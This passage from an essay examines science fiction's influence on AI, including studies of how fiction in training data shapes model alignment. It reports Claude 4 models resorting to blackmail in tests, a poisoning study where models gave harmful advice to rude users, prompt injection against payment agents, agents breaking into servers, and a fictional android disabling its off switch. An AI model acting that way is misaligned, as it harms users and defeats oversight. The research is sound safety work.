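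*WarGames* shows that a description of the present can also be a warning. Forster, too, exaggerated habits he saw around him. Le Guin and Jemisin have a strong case against treating novelists as experts on the future. A novelist knows no more than anyone else about what a superhuman AI would do, so a frightening plot isn't evidence that the danger is real. At most it gives readers a reason to ask someone who might know, as Reagan asked Vessey.

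In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said science-fiction writers had noticed the difficulty of seeing past that point early, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". An author can't write convincing plans for a character far more intelligent than the author.

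Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, though he also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. The wall he described makes it hard to write about what a superhuman machine would think, but the years before anyone builds one are much easier to write about. A novelist can still imagine which company takes a shortcut and which regulator ignores it. Brin tells Gizmodo that open criticism could reveal a dangerous AI's flaws in time, and a story could show that process working or failing. Vinge himself kept writing fiction. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) confines superhuman minds to the outer parts of the galaxy, so most of the characters can be people and aliens that readers understand.

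Lois McMaster Bujold is happy for science fiction to serve as "cultural brainstorming", but she tells Nautilus that fiction rewards drama, while solving real problems takes prudence. Writers will therefore tend to pick dangers that make exciting scenes, even when they write about the near future. This is not a strict rule, since Leinster wrote an entertaining story about Joe, a machine that is merely too helpful, but far more people have heard of Skynet.

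In 2025 James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, told CNN that he was having trouble starting a new *Terminator* script because real events might overtake whatever he wrote. This is mostly a problem for films, which take years to make, whereas a magazine can publish a short story within weeks. A story that events overtake still has value as a story about the present, which readers can compare with what they see. But Cameron's difficulty weakens the case for spending years on a warning about the next few months. A writer who works slowly has to write about a more distant future, which involves more guessing.

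### Warnings read as blueprints

In a popular joke posted on Twitter in 2021, an author invents the "Torment Nexus" as a cautionary tale, and a technology company later proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel that warned against it. The novelist Charles Stross made the same complaint seriously in Scientific American, writing of "dystopian novels mistaken for instruction manuals". His examples included Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Peter Thiel's funding of research into AI and longer lives, and Mark Zuckerberg's attempt to build the metaverse from Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*.

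The economist Noah Smith, in *In defense of science fiction*, replies that hardly anything on this list comes from a warning. Fiction usually presents settling space, longer life and virtual worlds as good things. It also has friendly AIs such as Data and R2-D2, and Smith says that rich people working on AI want to build something like them, not like HAL. He is right about Mars but less convincing about the metaverse, because *Snow Crash* is a dystopia, as Stross told Nautilus.

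Smith also notes that Stross makes a second, almost opposite accusation. Stross blames early magazine editors such as Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell for filling science fiction with the politics of capitalism and the frontier, which today's billionaires then absorbed. If so, the billionaires understood the stories. Smith suspects instead that people with such politics prefer books that agree with them. Surveys of science-fiction fans also leave it unclear whether the stories shaped the fans' views or the fans chose stories that matched them.

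Doctorow has more direct evidence that readers misunderstand warnings. His first novel shows how an economy based on reputation lets people who had a little early luck stay on top. He meant it to horrify readers, but he tells Nautilus that many have sent him friendly emails saying they were so excited that they planned to build the system. Stross now wishes his novel *Accelerando* had put more emphasis on how badly the arrival of superhuman intelligence turns out for humanity.

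Musk misreads Iain M. Banks in a different way. He named three of SpaceX's rocket-landing drone ships after starships in Banks's *Culture* novels, and he has called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks." The Culture is a utopia, so Musk isn't mistaking a warning for a plan, but Nautilus points out that Banks's utopia has no room for billionaires with enormous influence. This is a problem for Stephenson in particular, who wants fiction to give engineers a shared picture of what to build, because a rich reader can adopt the spaceships in that picture and ignore the politics.

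Lepore believes that people who misread science fiction have done great damage. Her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026, describes a world in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never agreed to it. She tells Kane that science fiction has imagined versions of this world since the 1860s, nearly always as a nightmare, and that the people now building it read a lot of science fiction but read it badly. She agrees with Chiang, who has compared the runaway AI that executives fear to their own companies. Lepore also blames Silicon Valley's libertarian politics, so even she sees science fiction as only one influence among several. Jemisin doubts the books have any influence, and thinks technology billionaires mention science fiction because it makes them seem clever.

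Anyone who credits *WarGames* with improving computer security has to accept that fiction might also inspire a harmful invention. Smith discusses the scholar Tyler Austin Harper, who thinks science fiction is useless as politics but effective at inspiring bad technology. One of Smith's readers calls this cherry-picking, but both parts of Harper's claim could be true. Inspiring a harmful invention may even be easier than warning the public, because a warning usually has to persuade many people, while an invention may need only one rich or determined reader. Writers can't choose that reader, but they can make the technology they warn about harder to admire. In Leinster's story, Joe gives a wife-murderer good advice, and it is hard to see how anyone could finish the story wanting that feature.

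### When the stories become training data

Years before ChatGPT, Brin raised the possibility that AIs would also learn from fiction. He told Gizmodo that films would teach people to watch AI carefully, but that the new AIs "will have watched all our dire warning films", and he wondered what those films might suggest to them. Language models do learn from fiction, although it is hard to say how much of their training data is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) says that analyses of Meta's LLaMA models reveal a "massive preponderance" of fiction in the training data. That can be true only of the books, because Meta put books at about 4.5% of the first LLaMA's training mix, and most of the rest came from web pages.

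In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI makes language models behave better or worse. They trained several small models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about evil machines such as HAL. Two more got ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in dangerous situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself.

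| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the artificial documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the bad ones. Their effect carried over to situations that the documents didn't cover and persisted through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The bad examples had a less consistent effect. After the same later training, the model trained on them from the start did better than the ordinary one. But when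 the researchers added such documents only at the very end of the initial training, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 73.5% before any assistant training.

The artificial documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science-fiction passages and film summaries, so this result is not specifically about novels. Fiction worked much less well when Tice and colleagues tried it on its own. One set of stories added a kind AI companion to out-of-copyright books such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and another followed an admirable character with an invented name through many places and periods. The researchers suspect that stories devote too many words to scenery and plot, or that small models can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a dangerous situation. The experiments also used models far weaker than current chatbots, and tested them by having them choose between two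 written answers rather than act.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success with fiction. They studied why the company's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in tests. Their explanation is that the models' safety training had covered ordinary conversations but not situations where the AI could use tools and act on its own. They think the models treated these unfamiliar situations as the opening of a dramatic story and did what they expected an AI in such a story to do. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

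The researchers had a language model write stories, none of them about blackmail, in which an AI behaves according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary conversations behaved badly much less often than one trained only on the conversations. In a larger test that combined documents about the constitution with positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers think stories help because a narrator can explain why a character makes a decision, but they say they don't know which features of the stories matter.

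In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found more efficient training material than fiction. They used just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gives thoughtful advice to someone with an ethical problem. These conversations worked as well on their tests as a set of examples 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests.

None of these results shows that science fiction caused the blackmail. Good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad, and Anthropic did not train a version of Claude without science fiction for comparison. The technical report says only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from such stories. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic was more definite in public and attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text that portrays AI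 as evil and determined to preserve itself. That text includes news, forum arguments and research on AI safety as well as novels. Kitzinger's complaint that scientists use science fiction as an alibi is relevant because Anthropic chose the training data, and its own researchers attribute the failure largely to gaps in its safety training.

A model can also pick up habits from stories that contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short scenes in which one person helps another. In 100 of the scenes, the helper reacts to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without those 100 scenes, the figure for rude users was under 1%.

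The same researchers found that models copy characters who resemble them. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The assistant trained on these scenes talked about bees. If this also holds for published fiction, which nobody has tested, a novel about a polite household assistant that quietly cheats the family could be a worse influence on a model than another film about Skynet. But the scenes had no real plot and were only 500 to 1,000 words long, and the model that learned to give harmful advice had seen such advice in 100 of them. We can therefore infer little from the result about the effect of one novel among billions of documents.

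This evidence gives novelists little reason to stop writing warnings. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the researchers had language models write about 7.5 million good examples. An AI company can do the same, or leave a particular book out of its training data. A novelist who wrote only cheerful stories about AI would deprive human readers of the warning and make almost no difference to the models.

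## Can fiction calm fears of AI, and should it?

Several technology companies and investors now pay for hopeful stories about AI for human audiences. They believe that decades of stories about murderous machines have frightened people more than the technology warrants. Whether hopeful stories can calm anyone depends on how they are supposed to do it, and people who hope for this effect have had quite different ideas about how it would work.

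### Getting used to the future

In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler described the stress and disorientation of people who go through too much change in too short a time. He recommended science fiction to prevent this, especially for children. He wanted them to use it to practise thinking about the political, psychological and moral problems they would face as adults, until anticipation became a habit.

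Blaze Media's claim that science fiction lets people acclimatise is a recent but weaker version of this argument. Toffler wanted readers to exercise their judgement, whereas people can acclimatise to almost anything through repeated exposure, including things that harm them.

Both versions need fiction to resemble what eventually arrives. Someone who grew up on stories about androids with secret feelings had little practice for a chatbot that makes things up. The setting may matter too. *Meaning Through Fiction* (Appel, Krause and colleagues) describes research in which Rapp and colleagues placed the same information in fantastic and everyday stories. Readers used both kinds to answer questions about the real world, but they relied less on the fantastic ones. If the same holds for stories about AI, one set in an ordinary kitchen should prepare people better than one set on a starship.

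Hearing about a danger doesn't necessarily make people calm about it. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, more people had heard of AI making humans obsolete than of any other scenario, and about half were still concerned about it.

### Asimov's safe robots

Isaac Asimov tried to calm readers by offering a counter-example to the fear that people's creations will turn on them. He called this fear the "Frankenstein complex" and gave it to characters in his stories. He thought it overlooked the safeguards people build into the things they make. Knives have handles, stairs have banisters and wires have insulation, so he expected a manufacturer who knew that robots could be dangerous to make them safer too.

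One believable, obedient robot in fiction is enough to refute the idea that an artificial being must destroy its maker, but it doesn't show how often real machines will obey. Asimov made his robots safe by inventing laws that were built into them, and nobody knows how to put unbreakable rules into a language model.

His plots are less reassuring than his argument. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots keep dragging researchers away from mild radiation, so the managers order a few robots without the rule against letting humans come to harm. When an irritated man tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among dozens of identical machines and eventually attacks the scientist who finds it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy quietly sideline people who oppose them, because they have concluded that humanity is safer under their control. Asimov's heroine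 is content with this outcome, but readers may not share her view.

In *Fear Not The AI*, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford (2015) makes an argument about real machines that is much like Asimov's. He calls Frankenstein a misleading icon and asks how likely a self-driving car is to suddenly decide to kill its passenger. "Zero, if you're smart in designing it," he answers. His answer depends on smart design, which an engineer who is in a hurry or misunderstands the system may not achieve.

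### Opening a fear to argument

A story can also calm people by letting them examine what they fear. Jo Lindsay Walton explains why in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*. A vague fear is hard to discuss, but once a writer turns it into a story, with a machine, an owner and a sequence of events, others can ask whether the events are plausible and dismiss the fear if it is unfounded. In the same way, a story can add credibility to a fear that had sounded too far-fetched to consider seriously.

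This lets fiction both warn and calm, because the writer doesn't have to decide in advance how frightened readers should be. A novelist writing about a household robot that comes to hate its owners has to explain where the hatred came from, and a reader who finds the explanation silly has a reason to worry less. The story of the family and the swindler requires no such explanation, because the assistant only has to be able to read invoices and make payments. A reader who follows that story step by step has a reason to worry more.

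The weakness of this argument is that an author controls the invented world. A skilled writer can make a groundless fear convincing, or hide the flaw in a comforting story behind a charming character. Someone still has to check the scenario against real machines, as General Vessey did for Reagan.

Walton describes the argument as the orthodox view among scholars of science fiction but disagrees with it, suggesting that the genre may be an especially bad place to think critically about AI. Recent stories mostly return to the questions of twentieth-century fiction, such as whether a machine can feel, love or rebel. Few deal with machine learning, the statistical method behind nearly all current AI. Walton lists harms that a humanlike character can't represent well, including automated decisions that deepen inequality, the energy AI consumes, and the loss of skills when organisations hand work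 to it. Portraying these harms as a robot uprising makes it harder to see who suffers from them.

Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) is one of Walton's examples. Late in the book, a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara to learn how her mind works. Engineers also find real AI systems hard to understand, because the systems' decisions come from patterns in data that don't translate easily into reasons. But Klara is a thoughtful narrator who often explains herself, so a reader could finish the novel believing that people can find out why an AI did something by asking it.

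Walton's criticism is persuasive about which fears writers choose to examine, but it doesn't show that examining a fear fails when the writer chooses well. In Holli Mintzer's "Tomorrow is Waiting" (2011), which Walton also discusses, a bored student accidentally creates a conscious AI in the form of Kermit the Frog, and things turn out better than she feared. The story may well calm a reader's fears, but it gives no reason to think that a less lovable machine would behave as well.

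### An eerie android and a burglar's robot

Psychologists have tested whether stories make people more comfortable with robots. They started from the uncanny valley hypothesis, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970. According to Mori, as robots become more humanlike, people like them more, until a close but imperfect copy suddenly seems eerie.

In an experiment published in 2015, Martina Mara and Markus Appel had some people read a short story about an android and others read a leaflet about it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, and the difference depended on how human the robot seemed to them. The story therefore changed readers' impression of the robot, which is different from improving their knowledge of what it can do.

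Appel and colleagues then tested the effect of a whole film. They recruited 65 students and kept the 56 who completed both parts of the study and did not already know the films. Of these, 29 had been randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with dementia befriends his care robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. The two groups were equally absorbed in their films. Right after the film and again about two weeks later, the students rated how clear an idea they had of robots that help old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and how willing they would be to use one.

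| Rating, on a scale from 1 to 5 | Difference straight after the film (approximate 95% range) | Difference two weeks later (approximate 95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Having a clear idea of such robots | +1.00 (0.54 to 1.46) | +0.97 (0.51 to 1.43) |
| Willingness to use one | +0.16 (−0.34 to 0.66) | +0.12 (−0.40 to 0.64) |

The film gave people a much clearer idea of care robots, and this effect hardly faded. The film had no detectable overall effect on their willingness to use one, but the experiment was too small to be conclusive. With about 28 people in each group, it had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.32, the average Rahmani and colleagues found for dramas in laboratory experiments.

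Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted one's principles, and each point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three figures gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points.

Only the first of these numbers comes from random assignment. The other two are associations, and people who already liked the idea of care robots would probably score high on both principles and willingness. The two scales also overlap. One item about principles measured reluctance to imagine such robots at all, which is close to measuring unwillingness to use one. If the film raised willingness by 0.30 points along this route but by only 0.16 overall, something else about the film must have lowered it. Appel and colleagues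 suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off.

These experiments measured only how people felt about robots, not whether they judged the risks correctly. *Robot and Frank* would be a good film for testing judgement because it shows a mild case of misalignment. The robot's job is to keep Frank healthy, and it helps him plan burglaries because the planning is good for his mind. It also admits to having lied to make him cooperate. A viewer who wanted such a robot without noticing the problem could give the same answers on willingness as one who wanted it and knew what to watch for. Even the clarity scale measured how well people thought they understood care robots, without testing whether they were right.

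### Who pays for hopeful stories?

In 2025 Google started AI on Screen, a programme of short films about AI, with the production and management company Range Media Partners. Google's *A short film program to explore AI on screen* asks for stories about the "emotional and ethical dilemmas" of living with intelligent machines, and for ideas about how people want to coexist with them. Sean Douglas, who wrote the first film, said the company wanted stories that were "not doomsday tales" and "not overly positive", according to Film Stories' *Google launches ‘AI on screen’ initiative*.

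His film, *Sweetwater*, stars his father, the actor Michael Keaton, who also directed it. A dead celebrity's son visits his childhood home and meets an AI hologram of his mother. Google's *AI on Screen premiere* connects the story to "generative ghosts", AI imitations of dead people, and says the hologram forces the son to face his unresolved grief. The critic Schwartz, in *Google’s AI Oscar-Bait Is Not the Only Place*, calls the film "AI agitprop", though the story doesn't sound like simple advertising, and points out that Academy voters passed it over.

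The Future Vision XPRIZE is larger and more openly optimistic. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs competitions to encourage new technology, invited three-minute trailers for films about hopeful futures. Observer's *XPrize’s Peter Diamandis Funds Films to Challenge Hollywood’s Dystopian Narrative* (2026) lists the competition's backers, who include Google, Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, the investors Cathie Wood and Ben Horowitz, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*. Peter Diamandis, the foundation's founder, told Observer that fear of AI was growing and would lead to serious social unrest. He blamed Hollywood for showing only bleak futures.

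Surveys give Diamandis's diagnosis little support, since Americans who often watched science fiction were, if anything, more favourable to developing AI. Diamandis also hopes to inspire young people, and the organisers seem to care as much about inventors as about anxious viewers. In an email quoted by Blaze Media, they told entrants that the world's great innovators "were all sci-fi nerds first" and that "believers become builders". Neal Stephenson, who sat on the jury, makes the same argument for hopeful fiction.

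*The Gifted*, by an independent film-maker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized, won the Future Vision XPRIZE in September 2026. In the plot summary in Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), an 11-year-old boy recreates his dead mother's voice and character in code, and something then emerges across the town's computer networks and quietly looks after everyone. The film-maker receives $100,000 in cash, and $2.5 million will fund a full-length version. 24-ore's *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese* describes the larger sum as an equity investment. The jury included Mira Lane, a Google vice-president.

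Both *Sweetwater* and *The Gifted* are about AI copies of dead mothers. The subject suits present-focused fiction because people can already make chatbots from a dead relative's messages. But the AI in *The Gifted* spreads through a town's networks without anyone's permission, which would alarm a security engineer however kind the AI was, and a horror film could use the same premise. The story is hopeful because its author decided that this AI would be good, which doesn't teach viewers how to tell a good AI from a bad one.

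The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, runs a programme called Existential Hope. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), an interview with two novelists, the programme's director, Beatrice Erkers, describes its work as circulating "more constructive visions of the future". She asks the novelists why people so often imagine empire and catastrophe. Ada Palmer, who is also a historian, answers that empires are easier to write about than something like the European Union because a few characters hold all the power. If she is right, money alone won't produce good hopeful stories, since a fair and well-run future has many people sharing power and few dramatic decisions.

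Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these programmes changed what people think about AI. *The Gifted* also won a public vote, but the vote only measured which trailer people liked. The XPRIZE entries would make it unusually easy to run a randomised experiment with many different stories, because there were more than 2,500 of them and Diamandis planned to put all the trailers on YouTube.

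### The case against calming people

Public calm about AI is profitable for the companies that sell it. The Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood isn’t ready for AI. These people are diving in anyway* (2025) points out that Google has invested heavily in AI and has "a lot riding" on changing the public's view of AI as a foe. In Germany, Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Technologie und Zukunft* expresses distrust of the XPRIZE's backers because of what happened to earlier promises that Google would open up the world's knowledge and Meta would connect humanity. The newspaper argues that such promises take second place whenever billions in profit are at stake.

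A sponsor's motive doesn't make a story false, and *Sweetwater* could be an honest film about grief whoever paid for it. But a sponsor who rules out doomsday stories from the start also rules out any that are accurate, and the audience never learns which scripts the sponsor rejected. It would be a good sign if Google paid for a film in which a company much like Google releases a system too early and hides the damage.

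Some fear is also useful. Benford calls fear "our best defense", because nervous inspectors will examine any AI that can act in the physical world and stop it before it does harm. So his case for staying calm depends on other people staying worried. The protection he relies on would weaken if films also reassured the inspectors or the voters who pay them. He was also too confident in inspection. He predicted that no adventurous algorithm would escape it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026.

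Comfort can turn into overtrust, in which people rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide 26 volunteers, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All the volunteers followed the robot again, although it had just guided half of them badly. The experiment shows that overtrust comes easily, but it involved no fiction, so it cannot show that films cause overtrust.

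People can become less afraid of AI without becoming less cautious about it. In the experiment by Schmidt and colleagues, a short conversation with a chatbot, in which people saw its mistakes for themselves, made them less afraid of it and more critical of what it could do. To calm people without making them gullible, a film would have to show its machine getting things wrong, and most makers of hopeful films have little reason to do that.

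### Does doom make people give up?

Frightening stories may themselves do harm. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, recommending books for Nautilus in 2026, writes that doomsaying "fosters decision paralysis, apathy, and resignation". She still considers AI dangerous to people's relationships and to their ability to think for themselves, and she insists that nobody can escape reasonable fears by looking away. She wants calls to action rather than reassurance, and she says such calls rest on visions of how people repair a broken world. One of her examples is Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), in which humanity has found a way to live after making its worst mistakes with machines.

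Vallor offers no data, and research on frightening messages supports only part of her claim. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that messages meant to frighten people changed their attitudes, intentions and behaviour by about 0.29 standard deviations on average. They found no conditions in which the messages reliably backfired. But the messages worked better when they also told people they could do something about the danger, which fits Vallor's distinction between doomsaying and a call to action.

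Most of those experiments concerned health, where the remedy is often simple. A smoker can stop smoking, but it is much less clear what a viewer should do after a film about superhuman AI. The resignation Vallor describes is more plausible in response to such a film, and a writer could reduce it by including a character who has a real chance of preventing the disaster.

Hopeful stories can cause resignation too. In his conversation with Palmer and Erkers, the novelist Ken Liu says that powerful people justify change by making it look inevitable, as if they were merely agents of history. A film in which abundance simply arrives leaves viewers with as little to do as one in which extinction simply arrives. Vallor takes a similar warning from Carissa Véliz's book *Prophecy* (2026), which argues that many predictions are instructions to let something happen. Véliz advises asking who benefits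 from a prediction, a question as useful for a technology executive's prophecy of doom as for Google's films.

### Accuracy instead of calm

A story about AI is better judged by whether it makes people's fears more accurate than by whether it reduces them. Some people fear AI too much. Someone who won't get into a self-driving car because it might decide to murder them has the wrong danger in mind. The car could kill them, but it would do so by failing to recognise something or misjudging a situation.

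People fear other risks too little. Someone may connect an AI agent to their email and bank account and worry only about hackers guessing the password. A swindler doesn't need the password if the agent obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, as the family's assistant did with the invoice. Security researchers have demonstrated this attack, called prompt injection, many times. The same person could easily refuse the car and trust the agent. A calming film might persuade them to ride in the car, but it might also make them more careless with their bank account.

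Psychologists can use signal detection theory to separate general nervousness from the ability to recognise danger. Researchers could describe situations to viewers, half of them dangerous and half safe, and ask which are dangerous. If H is the share of dangerous situations that viewers call dangerous, and F is the share of safe ones that they call dangerous, their sensitivity is z(H) − z(F). The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The invented results below show how viewers of different films might score.

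| | Dangerous situations called dangerous (H) | Safe situations called dangerous (F) | Average of the two | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any film | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.78 |
| After a soothing film | 50% | 22% | 36% | 0.77 |
| After a frightening film | 85% | 60% | 72.5% | 0.78 |
| After an informative film | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 |

The soothing film reduces people's fear and the frightening film increases it, but neither helps them tell danger from safety. The informative film more than doubles their sensitivity to that difference and hardly changes their average level of fear. A survey that measured only how worried people were about AI would therefore miss most of the informative film's effect.

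This method works only where somebody knows which situations are dangerous. Researchers can find that out for payment agents, but not for superhuman AI, where experts disagree about the size of the risk and there is no record of past cases. A test for superhuman AI would have to cover people's reasons instead of their estimates. Researchers could check, for instance, whether viewers understand that a machine can be dangerous without hating anyone, and whether they can name something that would make them more or less worried. A film would fail this test if it left its audience certain of either doom or safety.

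A novelist like Andy Weir has no obligation to pass it, but Google and the XPRIZE's backers are in a different position because they fund films to change how the public sees technology.

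## Should fiction respond to the AI that exists now?

Ted Chiang thinks science fiction's old questions about thinking machines don't fit the AI people have now. At a Spanish festival in 2026, he told Gamereactor in *The science, the fiction, the thought* that the question in earlier stories was whether people should hand their decisions to a machine. He considers that a good question because there are real arguments for and against relying on a machine that decides better than humans, or just differently. He thinks today's question is closer to "Should you turn your decision-making over to Amazon?" and that the answer is clearly no.

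Chiang argues that technology companies benefit when people debate whether a machine thinks better than they do, because the debate distracts them from the companies' growing power. If he is right, even a frightening novel about a superhuman mind helps the companies by drawing attention to the machine's intelligence, and it could do this even to readers who know the story is invented. Older science fiction might lead readers to ask whether a family's household assistant understands what they need, but Chiang's argument would lead them to ask who earns a commission when it cancels one insurance policy and buys another.

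In his conversation with Anders, Chiang also endorses Ali Alkhatib's 2024 description of AI as a political project to move authority from individuals to centralised power. He says it is easy to see how AI helps capital against labour but "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital."

The answer to the Amazon question may be obvious, but many people who would give it still let a company choose their route to work and their next purchase to save time. A philosopher may have little to add to that, but a novelist could write a whole book about someone who keeps doing what they have decided not to do. A more serious problem is that Chiang treats AI as a tool that serves its owner, but the owner neither wanted nor asked for the break-ins of July 2026.

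### Machine minds without the advertising

In an essay for The Atlantic in June 2026, Chiang argued that chatbots are fictional characters. Toohey (2026) summarises his reasoning in *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*. If a language model is given the opening of a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, it will write both parts, and nobody thinks it has created two conscious men. The model does the same thing when the characters are a user and a helpful chatbot and a person types the user's lines, so the chatbot is fictional too.

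This is a good reason not to treat moving dialogue as evidence of a mind. It doesn't prove that nothing in the system could be conscious, and it doesn't make the character harmless, since a chatbot playing a character can still send money to a swindler if it has access to a bank account. But it does suggest that novelists are well placed to explain chatbots, because their readers already grieve for Anna Karenina without believing that a real woman died. TIME noted in 2023 that fiction offered few examples of a machine that uses language well and has no mind, so writers have plenty left to explore.

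Anders wants to keep writing about conscious machines because writers have long used them to explore personhood, slavery and the abuse of workers. She compares them to time travel, which no reader expects to become real soon, though time travel differs in that no company claims to be close to selling it.

Chiang suggested several ways to keep readers from confusing fictional conscious machines with present AI. A writer can write about the failings of present systems instead, for instance an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. A writer can also put the conscious machine in a setting that readers won't mistake for the near future, such as the distant future, an altered past or an invented world like China Miéville's Bas-Lag. Or the writer can explain the science behind the machine, as mid-twentieth-century science fiction did, to make clear that it isn't a language model.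 Chiang didn't promise that these approaches would work, because "you cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading." Lepore made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley in her interview with Kane.

Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019) is set in an altered 1982 in which the computer scientist Alan Turing is still alive, and its android is nothing like a language model. Even so, Lethbridge News Now's interview *I robot?* (2019) moves straight from the android to McEwan's own Amazon voice assistant, which he was thinking of unplugging after learning that Amazon's staff had listened to people's recordings. One interview is limited evidence, and McEwan evidently didn't mind the comparison, but the altered past did not keep real products out of the conversation.

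Stories about the failings of language models will age as the models improve. A comic story from 2023 about a chatbot that can't add is already dated. *Justice for Dr. Pulaski* (ADH, 2026), a newsletter essay comparing old science fiction with events, mentions mathematicians who are "livid" about discoveries made with AI. A story about who profits from the chatbot's advice should last longer, because better arithmetic doesn't change who owns the chatbot.

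### Do fictional minds make people overrate chatbots?

The novelist L. R. Lam tells TechRadar in *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* that stories about conscious AI "feed back into people thinking LLMs are more than they are", a claim that researchers could test. Lam worries that people will then trust a chatbot's answers without checking them. In the same article, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, agrees that stories reinforce a bias toward treating fluent speech as a sign of intelligence. Robots in stories have to talk to the other characters, so audiences keep seeing the two together. But she thinks the bias was there already, and she doesn't hold science fiction responsible for it.

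In a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that about two-thirds thought ChatGPT had at least some capacity for conscious experience. People who used it more often were more likely to think so, though this belief could be a cause of their heavier use rather than a result of it. The survey doesn't show that science fiction influenced these views.

Older research supports Singler. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, though no story had taught them to see triangles that way. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that turned a person's typed remarks into questions. He was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she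 could talk to it alone.

Fiction could still strengthen the tendency. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about a conscious robot, a robot with no inner life, or something unrelated. The participants would then use a chatbot programmed to make mistakes, and the researchers would count how many of its answers each person checked.

Lam's claim also combines two separate beliefs, that a machine is conscious and that its answers can be trusted. People know that other humans are conscious and still check what some of them say. If stories have made anyone too trusting, the more likely cause is fictional machines that give reliable answers, such as Leinster's Joe or the android Data in *Star Trek*. ADH used to resent Dr Pulaski, the ship's doctor who doubts that Data is a person, but now thinks she "has a point" after dealing with much less reliable AI products.

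### Living with a machine that seems to care

Much of the best present-focused fiction is about feelings rather than information. In a Guardian interview that the novelist and critic Allan quotes, McEwan said he wanted to explore the "human dilemmas of being close up to something that you know to be artificial". He contrasted this with faster-than-light travel in "anti-gravity boots", and Allan is unimpressed by the suggestion that his subject was more serious. In the 1940s, Asimov was already writing about people who live with robots. At the Hay Festival, McEwan was friendlier to the genre and called his own work "earth-bound science fiction".

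In Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me*, Charlie spends a windfall on Adam, an £86,000 android, and later hears him having sex with Miranda, the woman Charlie loves. When Charlie confronts him, according to The Economist's *In “Machines Like Me”, Ian McEwan asks an age-old question*, Adam breaks Charlie's wrist and then disables his own off switch. Adam also reports Miranda to the authorities for lying in court to punish a rapist. In an essay for the website Edge, also titled *Machines Like Me*, McEwan explains that people prefer the rule of law to revenge until they love the person taking revenge, and that a machine made from humanity's best principles might not waver. The New Statesman says the novel's androids "care too much, for everyone".

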